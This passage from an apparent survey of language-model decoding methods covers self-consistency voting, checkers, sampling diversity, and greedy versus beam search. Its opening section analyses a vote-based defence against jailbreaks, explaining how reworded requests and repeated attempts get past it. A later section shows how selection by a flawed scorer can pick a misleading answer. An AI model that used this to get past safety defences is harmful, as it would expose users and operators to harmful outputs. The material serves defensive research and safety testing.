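4. Take a majority vote, and return one of the answers that agree with the majority.

If most answers are harmful, the method returns a harmful one. Voting therefore makes the more common outcome even more common. The table shows this for ten copies, where at least six harmful answers are needed for a harmful majority:

| Chance of a harmful answer to one copy | Chance that the method returns a harmful answer |
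|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 80% | 97% |

How well this works depends on how fragile the attack is. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), which develops a probabilistic guarantee for the method, calls an added string $k$-unstable if the attack always fails when at least $k$ of the string's characters change. Suppose a 50-character string is 3-unstable and each character has a 10% chance of changing. The attack then fails on at least 89% of the copies, and the chance of a harmful majority among ten copies is below 0.03%.

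An attack in ordinary language needn't be fragile. When Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful requests, one rewording gave Llama-3.1-8B a 28% risk without any special string of characters. A few typing errors may leave the meaning of such a request intact, and *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) objects that changing characters can also make a harmless request harder to understand. A defence can paraphrase the prompt instead, but *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that a second language model for paraphrasing or judging adds a lot of computation and may itself need protection from attacks.

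The vote also doesn't stop an opponent who keeps trying. If one altered copy has a 20% chance of getting a harmful answer, the vote lowers this to 0.6% per request. But every new request gets new random changes, so after 100 requests the opponent has a 47% chance of at least one harmful answer. The service will have generated 1,000 answers by then, ten times as many as without the defence.

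## How can one get several answers that are both different and correct?

The most dependable way is to sample more answers than needed, check each one, and keep the correct ones that differ in meaning. This can fail because samples often repeat the same idea and checkers accept some wrong answers. Variety also helps when only one answer is needed. Solutions that use independent methods tend to contain different mistakes, so their agreement is evidence that the answer is right.

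### Why agreement carries information

Suppose three solvers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

The vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If the three solvers always make their mistakes on the same questions, they always vote alike, and the vote is right only 70% of the time.

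Repeated samples from one model usually fall between these two cases, because some questions are harder for the model than others. If the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 50% on the rest, it still averages 70%, but a majority vote of three samples reaches only 73.6%. On a question that each sample gets right 40% of the time, the vote lowers the chance of success to 35.2%.

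Voting can tolerate more wrong samples when a question has many possible answers, because the right answer doesn't need a majority, only more votes than any other answer. If 40% of samples give the right answer and the other 60% divide evenly among six wrong ones, the right answer gets about four times as many votes as any other. But if 40% are right and 45% share one wrong answer, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer.

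### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this idea into a decoding method:

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before the final answer.
2. Sample several solutions. The main experiments used 40.
3. Return the final answer that the most solutions reach.

The share of votes for an answer $a$ estimates its total probability over all the reasoning $r$ that leads to it:

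$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r, a \mid x)$$

Greedy decoding and beam search look for one probable text. Suppose a single solution with probability 0.10 leads to a wrong answer, while 20 different solutions with probability 0.03 each lead to the right one. The most probable solution is then wrong, although the right answer has a total probability of 0.60.

In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. Greedy decoding gave 40 miles. Two sampled solutions reached the correct 25 miles in different ways, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by first locating the second stop.

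On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. The much weaker UL2-20B went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Both models are now obsolete, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten samples, since accuracy usually levelled off quickly. They also found that answers that more samples agreed on were more often right, so a split vote can be a sign that the answer is wrong.

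Weighting the votes by the model's own probabilities did not improve accuracy. When each solution's vote counted in proportion to its probability, PaLM's accuracy was only 59.9%. Correcting the probabilities for length raised it to 74.1%, about the same as a plain count, because the corrected probabilities of different solutions were nearly equal.

### Voting over beams and over samples

Wang and colleagues also compared sampling with beam search, using UL2-20B. In the table, "top beam" is the text that beam search ranks highest, and the other rows show the results of a vote over all the texts. AQuA consists of multiple-choice algebra problems and MultiArith of multi-step arithmetic problems.

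| Test and method | 1 text | 5 texts | 10 texts | 20 texts | 40 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, top beam | 23.6% | 19.3% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 10.2% |
| AQuA, vote over beam | 23.6% | 19.8% | 21.2% | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| AQuA, vote over samples | 19.7% | 24.9% | 25.3% | 26.7% | 26.9% |
| MultiArith, top beam | 10.7% | 12.0% | 11.3% | 11.0% | 10.5% |
| MultiArith, vote over beam | 10.7% | 11.8% | 11.4% | 12.3% | 10.8% |
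| MultiArith, vote over samples | 9.5% | 11.3% | 12.3% | 13.7% | 14.7% |

A single sample did worse than greedy decoding on both tests, so sampling helped only when combined with the vote. With ten or more texts, voting over samples was the best method on both. Wang and colleagues say it beat voting over beams because beam search's texts are similar to one another. The comparison isolates the effect of how the candidates were generated well, but UL2-20B could barely do these tasks. AQuA has five options per question, so guessing would score about 20%.

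### When the right answer is rare

A majority vote can't select a correct answer that is less common than some wrong one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 solutions to each of a set of math problems and found that, for many problems, a few solutions were correct but the vote did not pick them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed such samples and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct solution for 98% of the problems, but the majority vote's accuracy stayed near 43%.

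Even the chance of getting at least one right answer grows more slowly with extra samples than the average success rate suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a problem 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten samples would contain a right answer for 96% of them. Iyengar estimates 61% from the success rates on individual problems. This is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

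Adding a second model helps less than expected, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B each solved 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. If their failures were independent, mixing their samples would have added about 5 percentage points, but it added only 1.6. Software agents show the same pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues, 175 submitted systems all failed on the same 26 issues.

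### What a checker can add

A checker, such as a set of software tests or a second language model acting as judge, can pick out a rare right answer that a vote would miss. How much it helps depends on its mistakes. Suppose each sample is right with probability $p$, and the checker accepts right answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. If the system returns a random accepted answer, Iyengar shows that its chance of success after $N$ samples is

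$$S_N = \frac{a}{a+b}\left(1-(1-a-b)^N\right), \qquad a = \tau p, \quad b = f(1-p)$$

The fraction is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and success cannot exceed it no matter how many samples are drawn. With $p = 0.2$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, success rises from 18% with one sample to 66% with ten, but the limit is 69%. On a harder problem with $p = 0.01$, the limit with the same checker is only 8%.

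An answer that passes after many failures is therefore more likely to be wrong, just as a flagged answer is more likely to be a false alarm when harmful answers are rare. If a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and only one sample in 50 passes, about half of the passing answers are wrong. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-evaluated answers that had passed a checker, and the share of wrong ones grew with the number of attempts the problem had needed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same in programming. Once it penalized wrong programs that pass the tests, further attempts soon brought diminishing and even negative returns.

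Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and hardly changed the system's success rate. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 samples.

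Checking can also do harm when there are few candidates. On SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per issue, rejecting patches that a judge scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. Some of the rejected patches were correct, and there was no second attempt to replace them.

Iyengar proposes measuring the models and the checker on a small set of problems with known answers, then using the formula to choose how many samples to draw, from which models, and how strictly to check. On new problems, the best version of this planner came within 0.65 points of the best plan in hindsight in every setting. Each fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The data come from older models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. A developer who changes models has to repeat the measurement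 anyway, because the share of wrong programs that passed one programming test ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

### How search exploits a scorer

Many systems give each candidate a score and return the highest-scoring one. This can make a small flaw in the scorer decisive. Suppose half of all samples are right, 49% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong in a way that the scorer rates above everything else. Apart from that 1%, the scorer always ranks right answers above wrong ones. The chance of returning a right answer is then $0.99^N - 0.49^N$:

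| Samples | Chance that the top-scoring answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

With enough candidates, a misleading answer will turn up by chance, even if nobody designed it, and the selection rule will pick it. Exact search produced empty translations in a similar way, with the model's own probability as the scorer. If a search scores partial solutions and extends only the best ones, an early scoring error can also eliminate every sound solution before it is complete.

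Iyengar proves that, as the number of samples grows, success with this rule approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores. That share can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers. A score that combined many checkers reached 86–93% on MATH-500, above the roughly 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA it reached about 43%, below the 46–49% for a single judge call. These figures show that a scorer can work well on one task and poorly on another, but they don't show success falling as samples increase, which happens in the example.

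A system can reduce the danger by drawing fewer samples or by testing the chosen answer with a checker it did not use to choose it. It can also pick at random among all answers that score above a threshold. With a fixed checker, drawing more samples never lowers this method's chance of success, though the checker's errors still limit it.

### Why more samples may bring little variety

Voting and checking need differing candidate answers, which ordinary sampling often fails to produce. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. They examined 14 language models and attribute this lack of variety more to the models' probabilities than to the sampling methods.

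They define validity as the total probability of all valid outputs. Diversity is

$$\text{Div} = \frac{e^{H}}{|V|}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid outputs and $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities among them. With four valid answers of equal probability, diversity is 1. If one of them has 97% of the valid probability and the others 1% each, diversity is 0.30.

Two faults make it hard to get high validity and high diversity together. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call one a failure of shape calibration, meaning that a few valid tokens get far too much probability compared with other valid ones. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, but it also helps the thousands of invalid tokens. Suppose a favourite token has score 10, nine other valid tokens have score 5, and 10,000 invalid tokens have score −3:

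| Temperature | Favourite | Nine other valid tokens together | Invalid tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.3% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| 1.5 | 32.9% | 10.6% | 56.6% |

The neglected valid tokens gain 5 points, while the invalid ones gain more than 54.

The other fault, a failure of order calibration, is that some invalid tokens rank above valid ones. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B continued a story that began with "In". The 208th most probable next token produced the misspelling "Ineeded", while the 35,007th was "Darth" and led to a good story set in Darth Vader's castle. Top-p sampling and similar methods keep every token down to some rank, so any cutoff that includes "Darth" also includes the token that produced "Ineeded".

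### How the experiments measured validity

Banayeeanzade and colleagues labeled tokens as valid or invalid by forcing the model to use each one, completing the text with greedy decoding, and having a judge model rate the result. For every possible cutoff, they then calculated the share of kept tokens that were valid and the share of valid continuations that remained reachable. Even at the best cutoffs, raising one share lowered the other, and this tradeoff worsened over three successive tokens. Larger models did only slightly better.

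A good token can have a bad greedy continuation, so Banayeeanzade and colleagues repeated the measurement with ten sampled continuations per token. The curves for the two shares hardly changed, so greedy continuations were an adequate proxy for this purpose, although some individual labels may have differed.

The judge is a greater concern because its labels matched human labels on only 80.9% of 100 texts, and random labelling errors alone can make valid and invalid tokens look more mixed than they are. Some other tests avoided this problem by using tasks with a known set of valid answers. When Llama-3.1-8B had to name a random US state, a cutoff based only on the number of valid tokens achieved full validity and full diversity. The model had therefore ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, and ordinary methods failed because they put the cutoff in the wrong place. When the task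 was to produce random numbers with a limit on their sum, even a cutoff based on the number of valid tokens fell short. The evidence for a faulty ranking therefore doesn't come only from the judge, but the ranking isn't faulty on every task.

Small losses at each position add up over a text. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of 20 positions, only about 1% of the valid texts remain reachable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also prove a limit for a simplified case in which valid tokens rank first and probabilities fall by a constant factor from one rank to the next. If nearly every output has to be valid, each position with a real choice roughly halves the maximum diversity, so ten such positions leave about 0.1% of it.

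To estimate how much variety a better filter could recover, the researchers had the model choose only among tokens labelled valid for two steps, then let it generate normally. For each of the other methods, the table gives the most diverse setting with a validity of at least 0.8.

| Method | Difference in meaning (higher is more diverse) | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) |
|---|---|---|
| Only tokens labelled valid | 0.40 | 0.69 |
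| Top-k sampling | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p sampling | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p sampling | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No filter | 0.25 | 0.86 |

(Min-p sampling drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's.) The filter is a research tool, since labelling thousands of tokens would be far too slow in practice. The difference in meaning also varied a lot, with reported spreads of 0.11 to 0.15, so the gap to top-k sampling is uncertain.

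### Steering away from familiar ideas

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling*, try to make parallel answers differ in their ideas instead of their wording. A language model processes a text in layers, each of which produces a new internal representation. Their method, exploratory sampling, works as follows:

1. Generate several answers at the same time.
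2. At each token, have a small second network predict the model's last-layer representation from its first-layer one.
3. Convert the prediction into token scores, and raise the tokens that the model rates more highly than the small network predicted.
4. Sample the next token, then train the small network on what the model actually computed for all the answers.

The small network gradually learns the patterns that the answers have already used. Its prediction errors therefore point to less familiar directions. The new score of a token is

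$$s_{\text{new}}(v) = s(v) + \beta\,\big(s(v) - \hat s(v)\big)$$

where $s(v)$ is the model's score and $\hat s(v)$ the predicted one. Suppose two tokens both have score 2.0, but the small network predicted 2.4 for one and 1.2 for the other. With $\beta = 0.25$, the scores become 1.9 and 2.2, and the less expected token's probability rises from 50% to 57%, if these are the only two candidates.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 2025 AIME contest. The chance of at least one right answer in 16 samples was 31.7%, compared with 30.3% for ordinary sampling, a difference of less than half a problem on the 30-problem test. A measure of the number of distinct ideas rose more clearly, from 0.32 to 0.46. They report that eight samples from the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B did about as well as 64 with other methods. The method slowed generation by at most about 4%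 in their speed tests.

With 64 samples on AIME, the chance of at least one right answer was 46.7% with the strength setting at $\beta = 0.25$ but only 30.0% at $\beta = 0.5$. In story writing, the method also produced more predictable text, which Zeng and colleagues count as better quality. This is weak evidence of quality, because human writing is often less predictable than model output. In mathematics, the samples included a right answer more often, but a user would still need a vote or a checker to find it.

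### Branching where the model hesitates

Xu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *DTS*, present decoding tree sketching, which creates variety only at selected points. The method samples one token at a time until the probabilities pass a test, then starts a separate branch with each of the three most probable tokens. The test requires an entropy $H$ of at most 2.5 and a varentropy of at least 1.5:

$$\text{VE} = \sum_v p(v)\,\big(-\log p(v) - H\big)^2$$

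Varentropy measures how unequally surprising the possible tokens are. Xu and colleagues intend the test to find points where a few distinct continuations are plausible. But when two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, varentropy is 0, so an exact tie creates no branch. The test is more likely to branch at positions that combine probable tokens with a tail of rare ones.

All branches grow in parallel, up to a limit of 48. The greedy version of the method returns the first solution to finish, while the stable version takes a vote among the first eight. Stopping early makes sense because shorter solutions were more often right in their tests, and a branch stuck in a loop never finishes. The table shows average accuracy on two AIME contests, GPQA and a set of logic puzzles:

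| Model | One sampled solution | Self-consistency, 8 samples | First to finish | Vote of first 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 22.3% | 29.9% | 37.0% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 7B | 41.3% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.7% | 22.3% | 23.4% | 27.3% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 44.5% | 52.7% | 54.5% | 58.1% |

The paper's headline result is a 14-point gain for the vote over a single solution. The average gain over self-consistency, which also votes, is about 6.5 points. Xu and colleagues report that their method needed less computation than self-consistency on AIME. The experiments don't separate the effects of branching and early stopping, so ordinary samples with the same stopping rule might have achieved part of the gain.

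Choosing the first solution to finish also beat choosing the most probable one, even after a correction for length. On the 2024 AIME contest, the 1.5B model scored 54.7% when the first solution was chosen and 38.7% when the most probable was. The advantage of short solutions may not carry over to tasks where a correct answer has to be long. Like self-consistency, the method uses variety to find one answer, so someone who wants several must keep the branches that the vote discards.

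### Varied prompts for safety testing

Safety testers also need variety when they use a language model to write test prompts. If the prompts repeat the same few ideas, testers will miss failures on other kinds of request. Suppose the model being tested fails on one of 100 kinds of request. If the prompt-writing model is equally likely to produce each kind, 1,000 prompts will almost certainly include the kind that causes failure. If it produces that kind with a probability of 0.0001 per prompt, the chance is 9.5%. With greedy decoding and a fixed instruction, it would produce the same prompt 1,000 times.

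A thousand harmless results can also give false confidence, because real users or attackers may ask for very different things from the test prompts. A tester can first list the kinds of request, then have the model write prompts for each and count how many kinds the finished set covers. Several wordings of each request are still useful, because rewording alone can greatly change a model's risk of a harmful response. The tester also has to check that each prompt still asks for something harmful, since a high temperature can produce varied but harmless prompts.

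## When are greedy decoding and beam search still the better choice?

Greedy decoding and beam search are still good choices when a task has few acceptable outputs and the user wants only one. Translation and short factual questions fit this description, but story writing doesn't. Greedy decoding also helps developers compare two versions of a system, because it adds no random variation to the outputs.

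### Why few acceptable outputs matter

Picking the most probable text is the best strategy if only an exact match counts. Suppose an answer $y$ scores 1 if it is identical to the right answer and 0 otherwise. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the expected score is

$$\sum_{y'} p(y'\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}\{y=y'\}=p(y\mid x)$$

so the mode has the highest expected score. As Aboulalaâ points out, this way of scoring makes no distinction between wrong texts. A translation with one unexpected synonym gets the same 0 as gibberish. Exact matching therefore suits a question whose answer is a name or a number, but not a story, which could have countless good versions.

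Suppose a model answers 100 short questions. On 80 of them it assigns the right answer a probability of 0.7, and on the other 20 it assigns the right answer 0.2 and a wrong one 0.8. Greedy decoding gets 80 questions right, while drawing one sample per question gets 60 right on average. Sampling does better only on the 20 questions where the model's most probable answer is wrong.

Translation lies between these extremes. A sentence has many acceptable translations, but most of the probable ones mean the same thing because the source fixes their content. Beam search works well here partly because it usually fails to find the most probable output, which can be an empty text.

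### Five tasks compared in 2022

Wiher and colleagues tested the same decoders on translation, news summaries, dialogue, stories and text written without a prompt. They used specialised models for the first three tasks and two sizes of GPT-2 for the last two. Five people rated 200 outputs per decoder on an 8-point scale, except in translation, where the decoders were compared using automatic scores. The table shows results for German–English translation and the larger GPT-2 model.

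| Method | Translation (BLEU) | Summaries (human rating) | Dialogue (human rating) | Stories that ended in repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 40.1 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 98.5% |
| Beam search, width 5 | 41.0 | 5.24 | 4.50 | 90.7% |
| Diverse beam search | 39.8 | 5.12 | 4.69 | 97.8% |
| Minimum Bayes risk decoding | 40.8 | 3.71 | 3.82 | 0% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 30 | 27.6 | 4.28 | 4.23 | 0.5% |
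| Top-p sampling, p = 0.85 | 29.4 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 5.7% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 17.4 | 1.83 | 3.33 | 0.1% |

In translation, beam search beat top-p sampling by more than 11 points, and greedy decoding came within a point of beam search. For summaries and dialogue, raters preferred the beam search texts to human-written ones. Sampling did better on stories, where the best story from greedy decoding or a kind of beam search nearly always ranked below the worst sampled one.

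Greedy decoding and beam search don't always do well on the same tasks. In summarization, raters scored beam search highest and greedy decoding below both top-k and top-p sampling. The comparison left out low-temperature sampling, which would have been a stronger alternative in translation.

### General-purpose models in 2024

*A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) filled that gap by comparing 14 decoders, mainly on Llama 2 models. It reported each decoder's best setting for each dataset. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model before and after it was trained as a chat assistant. Higher scores are better.

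| Model and task | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Sampling, best temperature | Top-p sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, German–English translation | 28.8 | 30.1 | 28.6 | 22.7 |
| Base model, school mathematics | 13.9 | 17.2 | 16.3 | 13.0 |
| Base model, programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 9.2 |
| Base model, one-sentence news summaries | 27.2 | 21.9 | 27.1 | 22.3 |
| Base model, continuing news articles | 40.1 | 41.3 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
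| Chat model, school mathematics | 24.8 | 28.8 | 25.5 | 24.3 |
| Chat model, continuing news articles | 58.3 | 71.0 | 83.8 | 76.8 |

Beam search ranked among the top three methods on 8 of the 11 datasets with a limited range of good answers. Temperature sampling often came close, but mostly at temperatures of 0.1 or 0.2, where it behaves much like greedy decoding. Temperature sampling's lead over greedy decoding in mathematics may be partly luck, because Shi and colleagues tried nine temperatures and kept the best.

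In practice, a developer rarely knows the best temperature for each request. When Shi and colleagues used a single temperature for all tasks, the average score of temperature sampling fell by 11.59% for the base model and by 3.90% for the chat model. Greedy decoding has no temperature to set. Beam search requires a beam width, but the chat model's scores depended little on it.

The choice of decoder mattered less after chat training. The standard deviation of the mathematics scores across decoding methods was 23% of their average for the base model, 6% for the chat model and 2% for a chat model with 70 billion parameters. Chat training had concentrated the probabilities on fewer tokens, reducing the average entropy on mathematics problems from 1.05 to 0.27, so the decoders' choices differed less.

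Beam search also had the highest share of correct facts in the chat model's answers, at 47.8%. Greedy decoding had 44.7%, slightly less than temperature sampling's 45.1%, so these results don't support using greedy decoding to avoid factual errors. In mathematics, voting over several sampled answers is a better option when there is enough compute to generate them. A vote over 20 samples raised the chat model's accuracy to 36.9%, compared with 28.8% for beam search.

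In translation, decoders guided by quality measures, such as minimum Bayes risk decoding, are an alternative to beam search but need more computation. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) cites several studies in which people preferred these decoders' translations to those from greedy decoding or top-p sampling. It also warns against judging such a decoder by the same measure that guided it, because that inflates its score.

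### Medical text

Presacan, Nik and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation*, tested 11 decoders on five medical tasks, using open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Beam search had the best average rank. The table shows the scores, from 0 to 1, for the best model on each task:

| Task and measure | Best method | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Top-p sampling |
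|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, BLEU | Contrastive search, 0.443 | 0.442 | 0.438 | 0.442 |
| Summaries, ROUGE | Beam search, 0.237 | 0.225 | 0.237 | 0.222 |
| Question answering, ROUGE | Beam search, 0.420 | 0.384 | 0.420 | 0.335 |
| Dialogue, MAUVE | Contrastive search, 0.938 | 0.914 | 0.887 | 0.931 |
| Image captions, ROUGE | Min-p sampling, 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.172 | 0.159 |

(Contrastive search picks one of the most probable tokens without using chance, but penalises tokens that are too similar to the preceding text.)

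The gap between deterministic and sampling methods is clear in question answering and tiny in translation. Across all tasks and models, deterministic methods scored a median of 0.0029 higher on ROUGE, a difference that was statistically significant overall but not within any single task. The study used only 100 examples per task, and ROUGE measures overlap in wording, so a summary with the wrong dose could still score well. The results support beam search as a reasonable default for medical question answering, but they can't show that the answers are safer.

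### Knowing when an answer is doubtful

Some systems pass an answer to a person when the model's confidence is low. This works only if confidence is lower for bad answers than for good ones. In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) measured how well a model's confidence ranked its outputs by quality under different decoders, on a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking.

Contrastive search did best on average, with greedy decoding close behind. When confidence was measured by the probability of the whole text, the average scores for Llama 3 8B were 24.0 for contrastive search, 23.6 for greedy decoding and 14.0 for beam search. For Zephyr 7B they were 31.4, 30.5 and 26.5. The averages printed for a third model, Llama 2 7B Chat, don't match its individual scores. Recalculating them puts greedy decoding ahead of contrastive search, 24.6 to 24.5. On programming problems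 most of the scores were negative, so the models tended to be more confident in their wrong programs than in their correct ones.

This favours greedy decoding over beam search, but not over sampling. In a small additional test on Llama 2, greedy decoding scored 31.2, top-p sampling 31.0 and temperature sampling 30.8. Hashimoto and colleagues didn't test methods that compare the meanings of several sampled answers, so a system that can generate many samples may have a better warning sign than any of these scores.

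### A single answer from newer models

In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024), greedy decoding generally beat a single sampled answer on most of the tasks tested. Later comparisons are less one-sided:

| Task and model | Greedy decoding | One sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Turning nested expressions into text and back, Phi-4 | 35.7% | 13.9% (temperature 1) |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 60.0% (temperature 0.6) |
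| Programming, a system of several models | 80.4% | 79.3% (default settings) |
| Logic puzzles, a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 | 95.0% | 97.2% (temperature 0.6) |
| Reasoning, Qwen3-32B compressed to 2 bits | 60.6% | 65.0% (temperature 0.6) |

The first row comes from *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), where the loss was small up to a temperature of 0.4 and largest for deeply nested expressions. We would expect this if one unlucky token can ruin an answer, since a longer expression has more chances to include one. The second and fourth rows come from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), and the third from *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025).

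*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), the source of the last row, shows why long reasoning is an exception. Greedy decoding got stuck in loops in 28.8% of answers, compared with 18.0% at temperature 0.6, and its answers were 40% longer on average. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1 gave equally good results for Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, but greedy decoding made the Flash models reason for much longer. Greedy decoding can therefore take more compute to produce an answer of the same quality, even though it needs only one run.

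### A case where sampling gave the least variety

Sampling doesn't always produce more variety than beam search. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite sentences, then generated 48 versions of each sentence with four decoders. They measured variety by grouping similar versions and counting the groups, treating any version that didn't fit a group as its own group.

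Diverse beam search with six groups of eight texts produced the most varied texts, and top-p sampling produced the least varied. Roth and colleagues call the six-group version "low-diversity" beam search because they also tried one with 48 groups. The 48-group version was less varied, probably because it produced many broken sentences that resembled one another.

Sampling probably did poorly because training had concentrated the probabilities on a few tokens. Roth and colleagues offer this as a guess, and support it by showing that the sampled texts contained fewer different word pairs as training went on. If training raised the probability of one version of a sentence from 0.2 to 0.9, the expected number of copies of it among 48 samples would rise from about 10 to about 43. Beam search with a width of 48 would still return 48 different texts, because it never keeps the same sequence of tokens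 twice.

The finding comes from two small collections of sentences and the two most successful training runs per decoder. Roth and colleagues also sampled only at temperature 1, so a higher temperature might have restored some of the variety. Still, the finding is a good reason to count the distinct answers from a heavily trained model before assuming that sampling will produce enough of them.

### Fewer settings and easier comparisons

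Greedy decoding needs only one run and no tuning. In speed tests by Shi and colleagues, beam search took 1.13 to 1.41 times as long as greedy decoding. A vote over 20 samples requires generating 20 answers.

Greedy decoding also makes it easier to measure the effect of a change to a system. Suppose a developer tests a new prompt on 100 questions, and each sampled answer has a 50% chance of being right. The score then has a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, and the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points, even if the new prompt has no effect. Greedy decoding removes this noise, apart from the small variation that rounding can cause at temperature 0, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty from testing only 100 questions.

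*EVALOOOP* (2025) chose greedy decoding because it is repeatable. On its programming test, 13 models lasted an average of 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling, so greedy decoding did not lower the average. Repeatability is less useful if the finished product will use sampling, because the developer is then testing a different system from the one people use.

Some current models don't let users choose greedy decoding. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) requested temperature 0 because its task has exactly one right answer, but some models rejected the setting and three ignored it. Another 25 didn't accept a seed, a number that makes random draws repeatable. According to OpenRouter (2026), a service that gives access to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k settings.

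### Which method for which purpose

| Purpose | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One short factual answer | Greedy decoding | Song and colleagues found it generally better than a single sample. The advantage is small or absent in some later tests. |
| Translation | Beam search with a small width, or minimum Bayes risk decoding if the extra computation is affordable | Beam search beat greedy decoding by about one BLEU point in the tests by Wiher and colleagues and Shi and colleagues, but not on medical text. |
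| Long reasoning | Sampling at the developer's recommended temperature, with a vote if possible | Pipis and colleagues found fewer loops at higher temperatures. Developers usually recommend 0.6 to 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). |
| Several different options | Sampling more answers than needed, then checking and grouping them; diverse beam search if the samples repeat | Ippolito and colleagues got varied replies of good quality by grouping a large set of candidates. Roth and colleagues found a case where diverse beam search gave more variety than sampling. |
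| Safety testing | Many samples per prompt, with the same settings as the finished product | Angell and colleagues found harmful answers to far more requests with repeated sampling than with one greedy answer. |
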